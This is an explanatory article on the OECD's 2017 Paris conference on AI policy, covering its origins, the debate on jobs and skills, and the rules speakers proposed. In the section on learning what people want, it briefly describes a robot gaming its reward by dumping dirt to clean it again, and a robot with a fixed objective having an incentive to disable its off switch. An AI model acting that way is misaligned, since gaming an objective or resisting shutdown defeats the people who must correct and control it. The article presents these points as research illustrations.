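# The OECD conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" (Paris, October 2017)

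## What was the 2017 OECD conference on AI, and why was it held?

"AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" was a conference on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held it at its conference centre in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. CSISAC (2017), the council through which civil society groups take part in OECD work, reported over 40 speakers. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the labour market*, the conference brought together policymakers, civil society representatives and AI experts from companies and universities. Trade unions also sent speakers.

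The organisers asked which policies and institutions should guide the design and use of AI, and how society as a whole could benefit from it, according to *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies* by Zahn, a former OECD consultant. In *What should governments be doing about the rise of artificial intelligence?*, Glance, an Australian academic, put the question more plainly as what governments could and should do to get the benefits of AI while keeping the risks down. The OECD had planned the meeting almost a year in advance as a step towards possible international guidance on AI, which came in May 2019 as the OECD AI Principles.

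### The OECD and its standards

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries. Its staff research economic and social policy, and its member governments use the research to agree common standards. Governments steer the work through committees, and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) was responsible for AI at the time. The magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT called the OECD a good place to begin discussing the digital economy and AI "in an exploratory way", because the subject would take a long time to develop and affect many areas of policy at once.

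CDEP eventually aimed for an AI standard in the form of a Council Recommendation, which a committee prepares and the Council, the OECD's governing body, adopts. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the other adherents expect it to bring its policies into line. The Council adopted the OECD's privacy guidelines as a Recommendation in 1980, and people repeatedly cited them as a model in discussions of AI.

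Most of the discussion in Paris concerned machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Glance reported a particular focus on deep learning, a kind of machine learning that needs a great deal of data and computing power. TUAC (2017), which represents trade unions at the OECD, distinguished "narrow" AI from general AI in its briefing on the conference. Narrow AI does one sort of task, such as translating text or making predictions from financial data. General AI would match or exceed human thinking and judgement across tasks, and TUAC judged that it was still far away.

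### Japan's proposal at Takamatsu

The push for OECD work on AI came largely from Japan. On 29 and 30 April 2016, the Group of Seven (G7) ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu, for the first time in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, chaired the meeting and proposed that the G7 lead international discussion of principles for developing AI. Japan meant to involve the OECD from the outset. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016), citing unnamed sources, reported that Takaichi would call for deeper discussions with international organisations such as the OECD.

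Japanese officials handed out a single page, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight draft principles for people who research and develop "AI to be networked", meaning AI systems that connect with one another. The ministry cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security there as a reference. Susumu Hirano, a professor of policy studies at Chuo University, told an OECD audience that November that the eight principles, which Japan was offering to the OECD, were modeled on the OECD's own privacy guidelines, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017).

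The extent of the other ministers' agreement is less clear than later Japanese accounts suggest. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* that the participating countries "agreed to" Takaichi's proposal for a non-binding framework. Takaichi's own description after the first day was more modest. The Japan Times reported her as saying that colleagues generally supported her call for further discussion. According to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016*, the ministers promised in their joint declaration to facilitate research and development in ICT, including AI, and stressed that policy should take account of the wider social and economic effects. After the Takamatsu meeting, the eight principles were therefore still a Japanese draft, which other governments were willing to discuss.

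At the closing press conference, which the ministry transcribed in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the British minister Ed Vaizey called Japan's approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles. Takaichi also said that the G7 should work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to assess the impact of AI and develop the principles. In *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), she traced Japan's AI guidelines to the 2016 proposal.

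In 2016 Japan's ministry set up an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society. On 28 July 2017 the group published draft guidelines "for International Discussions", as the ministry announced in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft expanded the eight principles to nine by adding collaboration, under which developers should consider whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.

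| Principle | Japan's handout, April 2016 | Draft guidelines, July 2017, as Tsuchiya summarised them |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (absent) | Pay attention to how systems connect and work together |
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgements |
| User assistance | Help users and give them suitable choices | Support users and make suitable choices possible |
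| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security |
| Safety | Avoid danger to the lives and bodies of users and others | Avoid harm to life, body or property, for instance through moving parts |
| Privacy | Avoid infringing the privacy of users and others | The same |
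| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| Accountability | Researchers and developers account to users and others with a stake | Developers "make efforts" to do so |

Several of the verbs became weaker between 2016 and 2017. The ministry first wrote of "ensuring" human control, but by 2017 developers only had to "pay attention to" it. English summaries of Japanese texts are weak evidence for changes in wording, but this one is consistent with the group's stated plan to offer the guidelines as "soft law", avoid burdening developers excessively and revise the text as needed.

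### The forum of November 2016

CDEP could take up AI at the OECD's Technology Foresight Forums, which had briefed policymakers on new technologies since 2005. Earlier topics included cloud computing, big data and the internet of things. Member countries chose AI for 2016, with what the OECD called "strong support" from Japan's communications ministry. The half-day forum took place on 17 November 2016. Hirano (2016), in *OECD Technology Foresight Forum Report*, told the ministry's expert group that some of the audience had to stand, although the event usually has conspicuous empty seats. Four of the eleven invited speakers on the main panels worked for IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and three came from Japanese universities or the Japanese government.

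Transparency was among the strongest themes in the OECD's summary, which the speakers reviewed before publication. Participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to dispute both the inference and any decision that followed. They also recognized that publishing a program's workings is not useful if no human can follow them, so some speakers proposed "reasonable transparency" and others preferred "explainability". Lynette Webb of Google said that developers currently had to trade accuracy against understandability.

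Speakers also repeatedly discussed how the gains from AI would be distributed. They feared a "winner-takes-all" technology, in which a few companies and governments with enough data and money would get most of the benefit, while workers in developing countries would bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs varied enormously. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, doubted that AI would cause unemployment and expected redistribution to be the largest problem.

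The participants also disagreed about how far ahead to look. The OECD had meant the forum to deal with "applied" AI, its term for narrow systems, but several participants felt that policymakers could not ignore the possibility of general AI. Bryson called general AI a myth, arguing that any intelligence, natural or artificial, faces far more possible actions than it could ever search through. This is an argument against unlimited intelligence, but it is weaker against a machine as capable as a person, because people face the same constraint.

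Several participants said that policymakers should convene stakeholders to consider the "social, economic, ethical, and legal issues of AI networking", and they encouraged the OECD to develop general guidelines. The OECD did not name these participants, but the quoted phrase appears almost word for word in Hirano's account of the Takaichi proposal, so the Japanese speakers were probably among them. Other speakers offered alternatives to Japan's list. Bryson recommended a British set of principles under which robots are ordinary products with a legal owner, and Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft cited six points from her company's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Participants also said that any common standard would be difficult because both ethics and the laws that put ethics into practice are often national.

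Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's division on digital economy policy, closed the forum by setting out a timetable. The OECD would do analytical work on AI during 2017 and convene a "multi-stakeholder discussion" that September with governments, companies, researchers, unions and civil society. If CDEP's members agreed, the OECD could then consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation in 2018, building on work in Japan, the United States and Britain and on private initiatives.

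### From timetable to conference

That discussion took place at the October 2017 conference, about a month late. The analysis had also been published by then, in the *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2017*, which supplied the overview of AI research near the start of the conference. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, by two OECD officials, Perset and Nishigata (2018), lists the forum, the conference and the *Outlook* as past work. It lists the scoping of principles, "in view of OECD Council Recommendation on AI?", as ongoing work. An OECD slide among CERN's *AISIS outcomes* starts the sequence earlier, with the G7 meeting in Takamatsu.

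The dates matter because Douglas Frantz, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, gave the G7 a larger role. On 24 October 2017, two days before the conference opened, Frantz (2017) wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that the latest G7 declaration had "mandated" the OECD to help ensure an open and informed dialogue on AI. The ministers' text is weaker. In the declaration they adopted in Turin on 26 September, the G7 (2017) ministers endorsed "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights, but did not mention the OECD in the paragraph on AI. In an annex, *Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies* (G7, 2017), they took on the task of ensuring such a dialogue themselves and looked forward to further exchanges "supported by the OECD". They cited Japan's guidelines only as one example of an exchange of views.

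This political backing was useful to the OECD, which was about to open a large conference. It can't be why the conference was held, since Carblanc had announced the plan ten months before the Turin meeting.

Frantz said the conference aimed to inform the OECD's future work and to begin engaging broadly with policymakers, researchers and the public sector. It was also part of Going Digital, the OECD's two-year project on digital transformation. Frantz warned against both overpromising and stoking fear, and thought that nobody could or should stop the development of AI. Frantz saw the useful question as what framework would promote ethical development and guard against abuse. Because the technology moved so fast, developers might have to build safeguards into the design, which gave industry a vital role. But Frantz considered accountability, transparency, privacy and discrimination "too big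 to be left to commercial enterprises", however well-meaning, and wanted governments and others to seek a global consensus on the kind of institutions AI needed.

### The programme

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gave the opening remarks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a companion text for the OECD, Kasparov (2017) welcomed the conference's timing because AI was already part of daily life. The overview of research followed his remarks. Other speakers showed what AI could do in fields from scientific discovery and satellite data to music, according to the abstract of the conference summary, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies* (OECD, 2018), published the following August. Governments also presented their plans, with Asian, Nordic and Baltic states prominent.

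One session dealt with jobs and skills. Mark Keese, who ran the OECD's work on skills and employability, moderated a panel made up of an economist, a specialist in testing adult skills, a trade union adviser, a Facebook executive and the head of the International Transport Forum. Another session covered transparency, oversight and ethics. Its speakers included Bryson and Konstantinos Karachalios, who directed the standards association of the IEEE, the international engineering body. Speakers at the conference also discussed privacy, safety and security, liability and competition law.

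The OECD invited its four advisory committees to the final session. They represent business (BIAC), trade unions (TUAC), civil society (CSISAC) and the internet's technical community (ITAC). Frantz summed up by saying there was a consensus that the conversation about AI should be broad and include many stakeholders.

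## What did speakers say AI could do, and what would it do to jobs?

According to Zahn, speakers from universities and companies said that AI, for now, helped people at work more than it replaced them. Stuart Elliott of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine posed the main challenge to this view. His study for the OECD suggested that AI was close to matching most adults at everyday reading and arithmetic.

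### Kasparov's opening argument

Garry Kasparov began with his matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue, which he beat in 1996 as world chess champion and lost to in a 1997 rematch. He thought this made him perhaps the first knowledge worker whose job a machine had threatened. In the companion text to his remarks, he wrote that losing was painful but that he came to see it as a human achievement, since people had built the machine and would benefit from what they learned. He added that the era of "human PLUS intelligent machine" could now begin.

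Kasparov saw job losses as part of a long history in which machines took over the work of farm animals and manual labourers, then manufacturing and simple calculation, and now office work. Each time, technology destroyed jobs before it created new ones that nobody had imagined. He admitted that he did not know who should be responsible for a robot's actions, or what a richer society without millions of its present jobs would look like, but he did not think this was a reason to stop.

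Kasparov thought slowing down would be a mistake. Machines would keep taking over routine tasks, so people had to keep inventing tasks that were not routine, and a slowdown would only make it easier for machines to surpass them. This argument assumes that a slowdown would delay new kinds of work but not automation. Slower adoption of AI would presumably delay both, and it would give people who lost their jobs more time to retrain. Kasparov also did not ask whether those people could do the new jobs, which became the central question of the jobs session.

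Kasparov ended by saying that thinking up new directions for AI to explore is "a job that can never be done by a machine". He gave no argument for this, and his own story of losing to Deep Blue is a reason to doubt it. Computer scientists had treated chess as a "holy grail" since the 1950s, yet Deep Blue won without understanding the game.

A week later Mari Kiviniemi, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, gave the World Policy Conference a medical example of people and machines working together. She said that pathologists who used deep learning had an error rate of 0.5% in detecting breast cancer, compared with 3.5% for pathologists alone and 7.5% for machines alone (Kiviniemi, 2017). This is the sort of partnership Kasparov had in mind, but the machine was less accurate than the pathologists, so the example doesn't show whether people still add anything once the machine is better than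 they are, as it already was in chess.

### Research and applications

Besides demonstrations in science, satellite data and music, the conference included presentations by governments, which mostly offered visions of the future, and by companies, which gave more modest examples. In the companies' examples, software still had trouble interpreting what people wanted from it, and self-driving vehicles had trouble interpreting their surroundings. Zahn reported that company representatives therefore warned policymakers to base policies on what the technology could actually do, not on science fiction.

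The companies had an interest in saying so, since rules for the AI of 2017 would probably constrain them less than rules for much stronger AI. It was still reasonable advice for existing problems, such as who pays when a self-driving car misreads the road, but it was worse advice for schools. Zahn pointed out that education systems change far more slowly than the technology, and a child who started school in 2017 would not leave until around 2030. Anyone planning that child's education had to guess what AI would be able to do by then.

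Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a similarly restrained view of the technology in an OECD video, *The Brave New World of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that recent progress has come mainly in pattern recognition and machine translation. In the same video, Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament who led France's AI plan, warns that AI tends to reinforce monopolies because it depends on huge amounts of data. The OECD uploaded the video in October 2019 without a filming date, and nobody in it mentions the conference. Christina Colclough, who spoke at the conference, also appears, so the OECD may have filmed some of it there, but this is too little evidence to count the interviews as part of the conference.

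### Learning what people want

Another proposal at the conference was to change how developers design AI. According to Zahn's summary, developers currently build AI to optimise an objective they give it, but they should aim for results that are good for people. AI could instead learn people's preferences by observing how they react to different outcomes, a technique called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

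Zahn did not name the speaker. It may have been Russell, who helped invent the technique and included it in his slides for a talk that January, but Zahn does not mention him, and neither does the OECD in its abstract of the conference summary.

Fixed objectives cause trouble because people are bad at stating what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. In the January slides, Russell (2017) added that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't achieve the objective when it's off.

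In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a robot watches a person and works out the goals that would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in it. A robot that adopted the person's goals as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. It would also learn slowly from someone who made coffee efficiently and ignored the robot, whereas a good teacher would stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

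The cooperative version treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot:

1. The human knows what she values. The robot knows only which values are possible and how likely each one is.
2. Both see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's values, and each sees what the other did.
4. The robot revises its estimate of the human's values, and the next round begins.

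Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though nobody has told them to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot doesn't know θ and starts by treating every value as equally likely. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

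Suppose the human thinks only of her own turn. She will make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. The robot sees the staples, concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

That goes wrong if θ is 0.49, meaning she likes the two items almost equally. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

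The researchers also ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did better after a demonstration meant to teach than after one that collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later reported an experiment in which people had to make a recipe with a robot. They succeeded more often with a cooperative robot than with one that used the older technique. Many said they had behaved the same way with both, which suggests that people teach without being told to and that the cooperative robot makes better use of that teaching.

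The game is hard to apply to public policy because it has only one human, who knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind. Governments deal with many people who want incompatible things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups with competing interests only as a possible extension. They also admitted that nobody can program the human to follow the optimal strategy. In 2017 the approach was a promising direction for research but far from anything a regulator could require.

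### Elliott's comparison of AI with adults

Mark Keese opened the jobs session with the worry that people might invent themselves out of work, which he said was more immediate than the fear that they might invent themselves "out of existence".

In *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, Elliott (2017) had tried to measure how close that was. He used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests people aged 16 to 65 on literacy, numeracy and solving problems with computers. The questions resemble practical tasks that come up in many jobs. Elliott asked computer scientists to judge whether current techniques could answer each question, but did not run any software to check. They could count techniques that researchers had demonstrated but few workplaces had adopted. Elliott then compared the computers' likely performance with that of adults at each of the survey's five levels.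 A person at a given level can answer about two-thirds of the questions at that level.

In an article dated 27 October, the second day of the conference, Elliott wrote that AI was close to Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, which would put it at or above 89% of adults in OECD countries. His full study found that about 62% of workers used the three skills it covered every day at a level computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily at a higher level, and the remaining 25% did not use them daily.

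Elliott thought this might make AI different from earlier technologies. When machines took over some jobs in the past, most people found others because they had skills the machines lacked. If most people don't have the skills that AI lacks, they can't adjust in this way.

The 11% figure depends heavily on the word "close". The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) followed up Elliott's study, and its opening chapter, *Setting the stage*, puts the same 2016 results at Level 2. According to a later chapter, *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the eleven computer scientists had expected AI to answer 55% of the literacy questions. Level 2 adults answer 41% and Level 3 adults 67%, so AI was about halfway between them. The level matters because about 10% of adults read above Level 3, but about 45% read above Level 2. Someone in the hall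 could easily have thought the 11% described AI's current ability rather than where it was heading.

Tests designed for people can also mislead when used on machines. A question about how many objects are in a picture tests whether a person can count, but it tests whether a machine can both recognise the objects and count them. A system may do well on the questions and then fail at tasks that differ only slightly.

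Elliott warned against reading the study as a forecast of unemployment. It covered three skills and left out others, such as common sense, physical movement and dealing with people. New production technology often takes a decade or more to spread, and sometimes never spreads. The OECD later reported that less than 1% of workers use literacy or numeracy every day without also using at least one of eight other kinds of skill, such as organising or physical work, which supports his caution about skills.

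### The argument over jobs

Frank Levy, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the audience was looking too far ahead. The OECD reported that technology had already affected people in repetitive low- and middle-skilled jobs, and that they were still the most likely to lose their work. In many countries the share of routine, middle-skilled jobs had fallen while the shares of high- and low-skilled jobs had grown. Levy expected this kind of upheaval to provoke severe political reactions, which would largely determine how countries adopted and responded to AI.

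Levy had been one of the experts in Elliott's project and had reviewed the draft, so the session's two most pessimistic speakers were not entirely independent of each other. But Levy worried about routine work that was already disappearing, while Elliott worried about general skills that most workers rely on. In his study, Elliott also questioned whether the hollowing out of middle-skilled work would continue.

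Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, agreed with Levy that nothing about the adoption of AI was inevitable. She warned against "technological determinism" and said that people shouldn't "go 'belly up'" when thinking about the future. She said employers and unions should discuss and agree on the kind of future they wanted. Her point limits what we can learn from Elliott's study, because experts can judge what a machine can do, but employers, unions and governments decide how to use it.

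Young Tae Kim, who headed the International Transport Forum, objected that people notice the jobs that technology destroys more than those it creates. James Hairston of Facebook added that AI could complement workers as well as replace them, and that it could raise productivity as populations aged. Some later evidence supports Kim's view. The OECD reported that openings for AI-related jobs in the United States rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to almost 150,000 in 2018. But those openings required skills such as data mining and deep learning, so they would not help many of the clerks and factory workers Levy had in mind.

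The OECD's leadership agreed more with Kim and Hairston than with Elliott. Kiviniemi said a week later that fears about work could be "a little bit exaggerated", because technology would change individual tasks more often than it eliminated whole jobs. She estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of having most of their tasks automated, and she expected another 32% to change profoundly.

Estimates like these depend heavily on method. Frey and Osborne, in the most widely cited study, rated whole occupations and put 47% of US employment at high risk. Researchers who allowed for differences between jobs within the same occupation arrived at 9% or 14% across OECD countries, as the OECD later explained. Elliott's 11% is a share of people whose test scores are above a machine's level, not of jobs, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

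Hairston thought governments should invest in skills and make it easier for workers to move between jobs, which he described as familiar policy challenges. Elliott agreed that they should invest, but replied that no education policy had ever, on a large scale, brought "80% or even 50% of adults" above the level computers were reaching. According to his article, 21% of adults with a tertiary education were above that level in literacy and 23% in numeracy. The highest national shares for this group were 37% in literacy, in Japan, and 36% in numeracy, in Sweden. Even if everyone went to a good university, therefore, most people would still be no better than computers at these skills.

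This was the session's strongest argument, and nobody on the panel seems to have answered it. The OECD concluded that governments would need either new ways of improving adults' skills or other measures alongside them, including social protection and talks between employers and unions.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The OECD repeated Elliott's exercise in 2021, again with eleven computer scientists. They expected AI to answer 80% of the literacy questions, up from 55% in 2016. The OECD attributed the improvement to large language models, which arrived in 2018. Companies at the Paris conference had told policymakers to concentrate on existing technology. Within about a year, large language models began to overcome one of the weaknesses the companies had described, AI's difficulty in understanding human input.

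The numeracy results were less clear. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined the panel for this part, and the experts disagreed about whether to imagine a separate program for each kind of question or one system for all of them. They rated AI lower at numeracy than the experts of 2016 had, which would mean it had become worse. The OECD called a decline implausible and suggested that the 2016 experts might have been too generous. Elliott's claim about numeracy was therefore already weaker than his claim about literacy when he made it.

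Elliott overstated what AI could do in 2017 but was right about where it was going. The experts expected AI to be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question in the survey by 2026. Leading models now prove new theorems, so everyday budgets and percentages are hardly a serious obstacle. Kasparov's "never" looks less justified. People still decide much of what AI works on, but now that AI can do original mathematics, it is hard to see why it could never choose the next problem.

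Later evidence also supports Elliott's reply to Hairston. The second Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people in 31 countries. The OECD found that literacy and numeracy had fallen or stagnated over the previous decade in most of its member countries, with larger and more widespread declines among people with little education. In its 2023 follow-up, the OECD suggested that schools might need to spend more time teaching students to use AI for reading and arithmetic. The OECD's *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (2025) offered curriculum developers a framework for considering how AI should change their aims and assumptions.

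## What rules did speakers want for AI?

Zahn reported that speakers thought existing laws on safety, security and privacy contained sound ideas but needed adapting to AI. According to the OECD, speakers worried most about transparency and oversight, discrimination by algorithms and abuses of privacy. They also raised new questions about security, safety and liability, and three talks dealt with liability.

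The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published 23 principles for AI in early 2017, after a meeting of researchers at Asilomar in California. Zahn gave them as an example of the concrete proposals that speakers presented in Paris. For example, if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. If a court relies on an AI system, a competent human authority should be able to audit the system's explanation. The principles also advise against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' advice in Paris to make policy only for current technology. The principles did not specify who would enforce them.

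### Transparency and oversight

Glance gave the example of American courts, where judges were already using machine learning to help set sentences. Nobody could tell how the software reached a result or which factors counted most. One legal challenge failed because the courts thought that the software's outputs were transparent enough and that its inner workings should stay secret.

By contrast, Marc Rotenberg, who spoke for CSISAC, wanted "algorithmic transparency", which he presented as a way to make AI democratically accountable. CSISAC (2014) defined this as the principle that data processes affecting individuals should be public. Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had urged OECD countries to endorse the principle at a forum in Tokyo three years earlier.

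According to CSISAC, Joanna Bryson and Konstantinos Karachalios presented civil society's views in the session on transparency, oversight and ethics. Bryson said that people should not compete with machines. She said they should build safe systems and extend their ethics to data systems, much as they had to the environment. Environmental law puts duties on polluters, so her comparison presumably means that the duties fall on those who build and run AI. Bryson later wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that law rests on persuading humans to behave in ways that keep other humans secure, and that AI does not change this.

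Engineers at the IEEE, Karachalios's organisation, had begun drafting a technical standard for transparency in autonomous systems. Such a standard can specify what a machine must record and who must be able to read those records, which is more detail than most laws contain.

The right kind of transparency depends on the use. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), which cites several of the conference talks, described three ways to hold a system to account. Engineers can sometimes prove that a bad outcome is impossible, as with software that counts votes by fixed rules. In other cases statistics may be enough, since people can reasonably trust an automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than pilots do. But someone who disputes a prison sentence needs an explanation of that particular decision, which can be short. Usually it is enough to know the main factors, whether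 a single factor such as race decided the outcome, or why two similar people got different results.

Explaining an AI system's results costs money, and developers usually have to plan for it from the start, which is hardest on small companies. Developers may also have to give up some accuracy, as Lynette Webb of Google had said at the 2016 forum. The OECD thought this loss might be worth it for predictions about reoffending, where people need to be able to find errors, but less so for climate predictions.

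Rotenberg's demand still covers patterns that individual explanations miss. A prisoner can learn why the software gave him a high score without learning that it scores his whole neighbourhood too harshly. People can discover that only by examining many results together.

### Discrimination

Zahn reported that researchers at the conference conceded that bias was a problem for both policymakers and designers. Glance pointed to Bryson's earlier work showing that the data used to train machine learning contains biases about race and gender. A system that learns from such data will reinforce those biases. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that an advertisement for highly paid executive jobs appeared 1,816 times to men and 311 times to women.

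Hiding race and gender from the software often fails to prevent discrimination, because other information, such as a person's shopping history, can act as a proxy for them. A developer can check whether shopping history is acting as a proxy for race only by collecting data on race. Privacy rules that discourage companies from holding such data can therefore make discrimination harder to detect.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose software predicts which defendants will reoffend and has the same error rates in two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. If 50 people in the first group will reoffend, it flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. If only 20 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so only half of its flags are correct.

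The software treats both groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and the groups reoffend at different rates, somebody has to make a political choice about which kind of equality matters more. A rule that simply bans "bias" leaves that choice to the developer.

In its November 2017 briefing, TUAC wanted unions to have a central role in negotiations with employers over AI, partly to prevent discriminatory algorithms. Workers can often notice a bad pattern in hiring or shifts before a regulator does, but only if their employer tells them that software is making the decisions.

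### Privacy

Glance wrote that many participants thought data needed government regulation more than any other part of AI. They worried about how organisations collected and used personal data, and about a few companies or governments holding most of it.

The companies complained that AI accessed, analysed and used data at a pace that was difficult to reconcile with established data protection principles. Under the OECD's Privacy Guidelines, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, say what it is for and not use it for anything else. These rules are hard to apply to machine learning because developers want as much data as possible and often can't say in advance what the software will find in it. For example, a hospital may want to train a diagnostic system on scans it collected to treat patients, who never agreed to that use.

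AI also makes it harder to tell which data are "personal", and the guidelines apply only to personal data. In 2007 researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film rentals with public reviews on IMDb to identify individual customers and their complete rental histories. Some software can infer a person's emotional state from how they type. If almost any data can become personal, regulators must either protect nearly all data or accept large gaps in protection.

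Clara Neppel of the IEEE suggested in her talk that an AI agent that knew a person's preferences could negotiate with other AI systems over who may use that person's data. This would spare people from reading long privacy policies, but they would have to trust the agent and its supplier with all the data they wanted to protect.

The companies described the conflict fairly, but their complaint was a poor argument for weakening the principles, since large-scale data collection was exactly what worried the other participants.

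### Security and safety

An attacker can sabotage a machine-learning system without breaking into its code. Glance described research in which corrupted training data could cause a car to misread a road sign with silver tape on it. An attacker can also alter the system's inputs without touching its training. In a well-known example, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and the software classified it as a gibbon with almost complete confidence.

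Security failures of this kind become safety failures when the software drives a car or runs a home appliance. Existing safety rules mostly dealt with finished hardware, but software can change after an inspector has approved the product. The speakers' advice to adapt existing law was most convincing here. Inspectors already knew how to check whether a product was safe in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. They needed to keep checking after the sale, and to treat tampering by strangers, even with just a roll of tape, as foreseeable.

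R. Freeman, who gave the talk *Evolution or Revolution?*, expected different kinds of AI to need different policy responses. Film recommendations and braking systems can both use machine learning, but a braking error can kill someone.

### Who pays when a machine causes harm

If a self-driving car crashes, the blame could fall on the car maker, the developer of the faulty software or the owner. Glance reported much discussion of this question and no real conclusions, although people generally expected car makers to be liable.

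H. Ingels spoke about the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which the European Commission was then reviewing. The directive makes a producer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless, a principle known as strict liability. The Commission had tentatively concluded that this model was still broadly appropriate. But AI made the meaning of the directive's basic terms, including "product", "defect" and "damage", less clear, which made it harder for victims to prove a case.

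Botero Arcila (2023) explained in *AI Liability in Europe* that it is hard to trace an injury to one particular act because AI can produce results that nobody explicitly programmed. A victim may find a claim too difficult or expensive to pursue, while producers can't tell what they might have to pay for.

Georg Borges, a German law professor, looked at gaps in liability for decisions made by machines. One option was to place liability on the "registered keeper" of a self-driving car, the person in whose name it is registered. Borges thought this would not work, because keepers should be liable only for risks they can control, and someone who merely rides in a driverless car controls very little. Others wanted strict liability for manufacturers for much the same reason.

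A good reply to Borges is that some countries already make a car's keeper pay regardless of fault, largely so that victims have an insured person to claim from. The keeper's insurer can then pursue the manufacturer, and is much better equipped to do so than an injured pedestrian. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, includes a later chapter by Borges on insurance and compensation funds, which can pay victims when nobody is clearly liable.

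### An example: the mower that kept learning

Suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower that keeps learning from their garden. It is safe when they buy it. By August it has learned to cut closer to the path and to treat small objects at the edge as grass, and it injures a visitor's foot.

Under the 1985 Directive, the visitor must prove that she suffered an injury, that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She can prove the injury with her medical records, but the defect will be much harder to prove. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, and the court takes into account when the maker first put it into circulation.

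The visitor can argue that a mower capable of learning to cut feet was defective from the start. The maker can reply that the defect probably arose after the sale, which is a complete defence. In most EU countries, the maker can also escape liability by proving that, when it released the mower, nobody had the scientific knowledge to discover the danger. To answer either defence, she would need the mower's records and an expert to interpret them, and the maker is likely to have both.

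The Commission appointed an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which recommended in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that producers be liable for defects that arise after sale from changes still under their control. In October 2024, the EU adopted a directive with a similar rule to replace its 1985 directive. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones.

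| Point in dispute | Mower placed on the market by 9 December 2026 | Mower placed on the market later |
|---|---|---|
| What the visitor must prove | Injury, defect and the causal link | The same |
| The maker's records | Access depends on national court rules | Once her claim is plausible, the court can order disclosure; if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect |
| Technology too complex to prove a case | No special rule in the directive | If proof is excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it |
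| Learning after sale | Not mentioned | The court must consider its effect on safety |
| Defect that arose after sale | The maker has a defence | No defence if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update under the maker's control |
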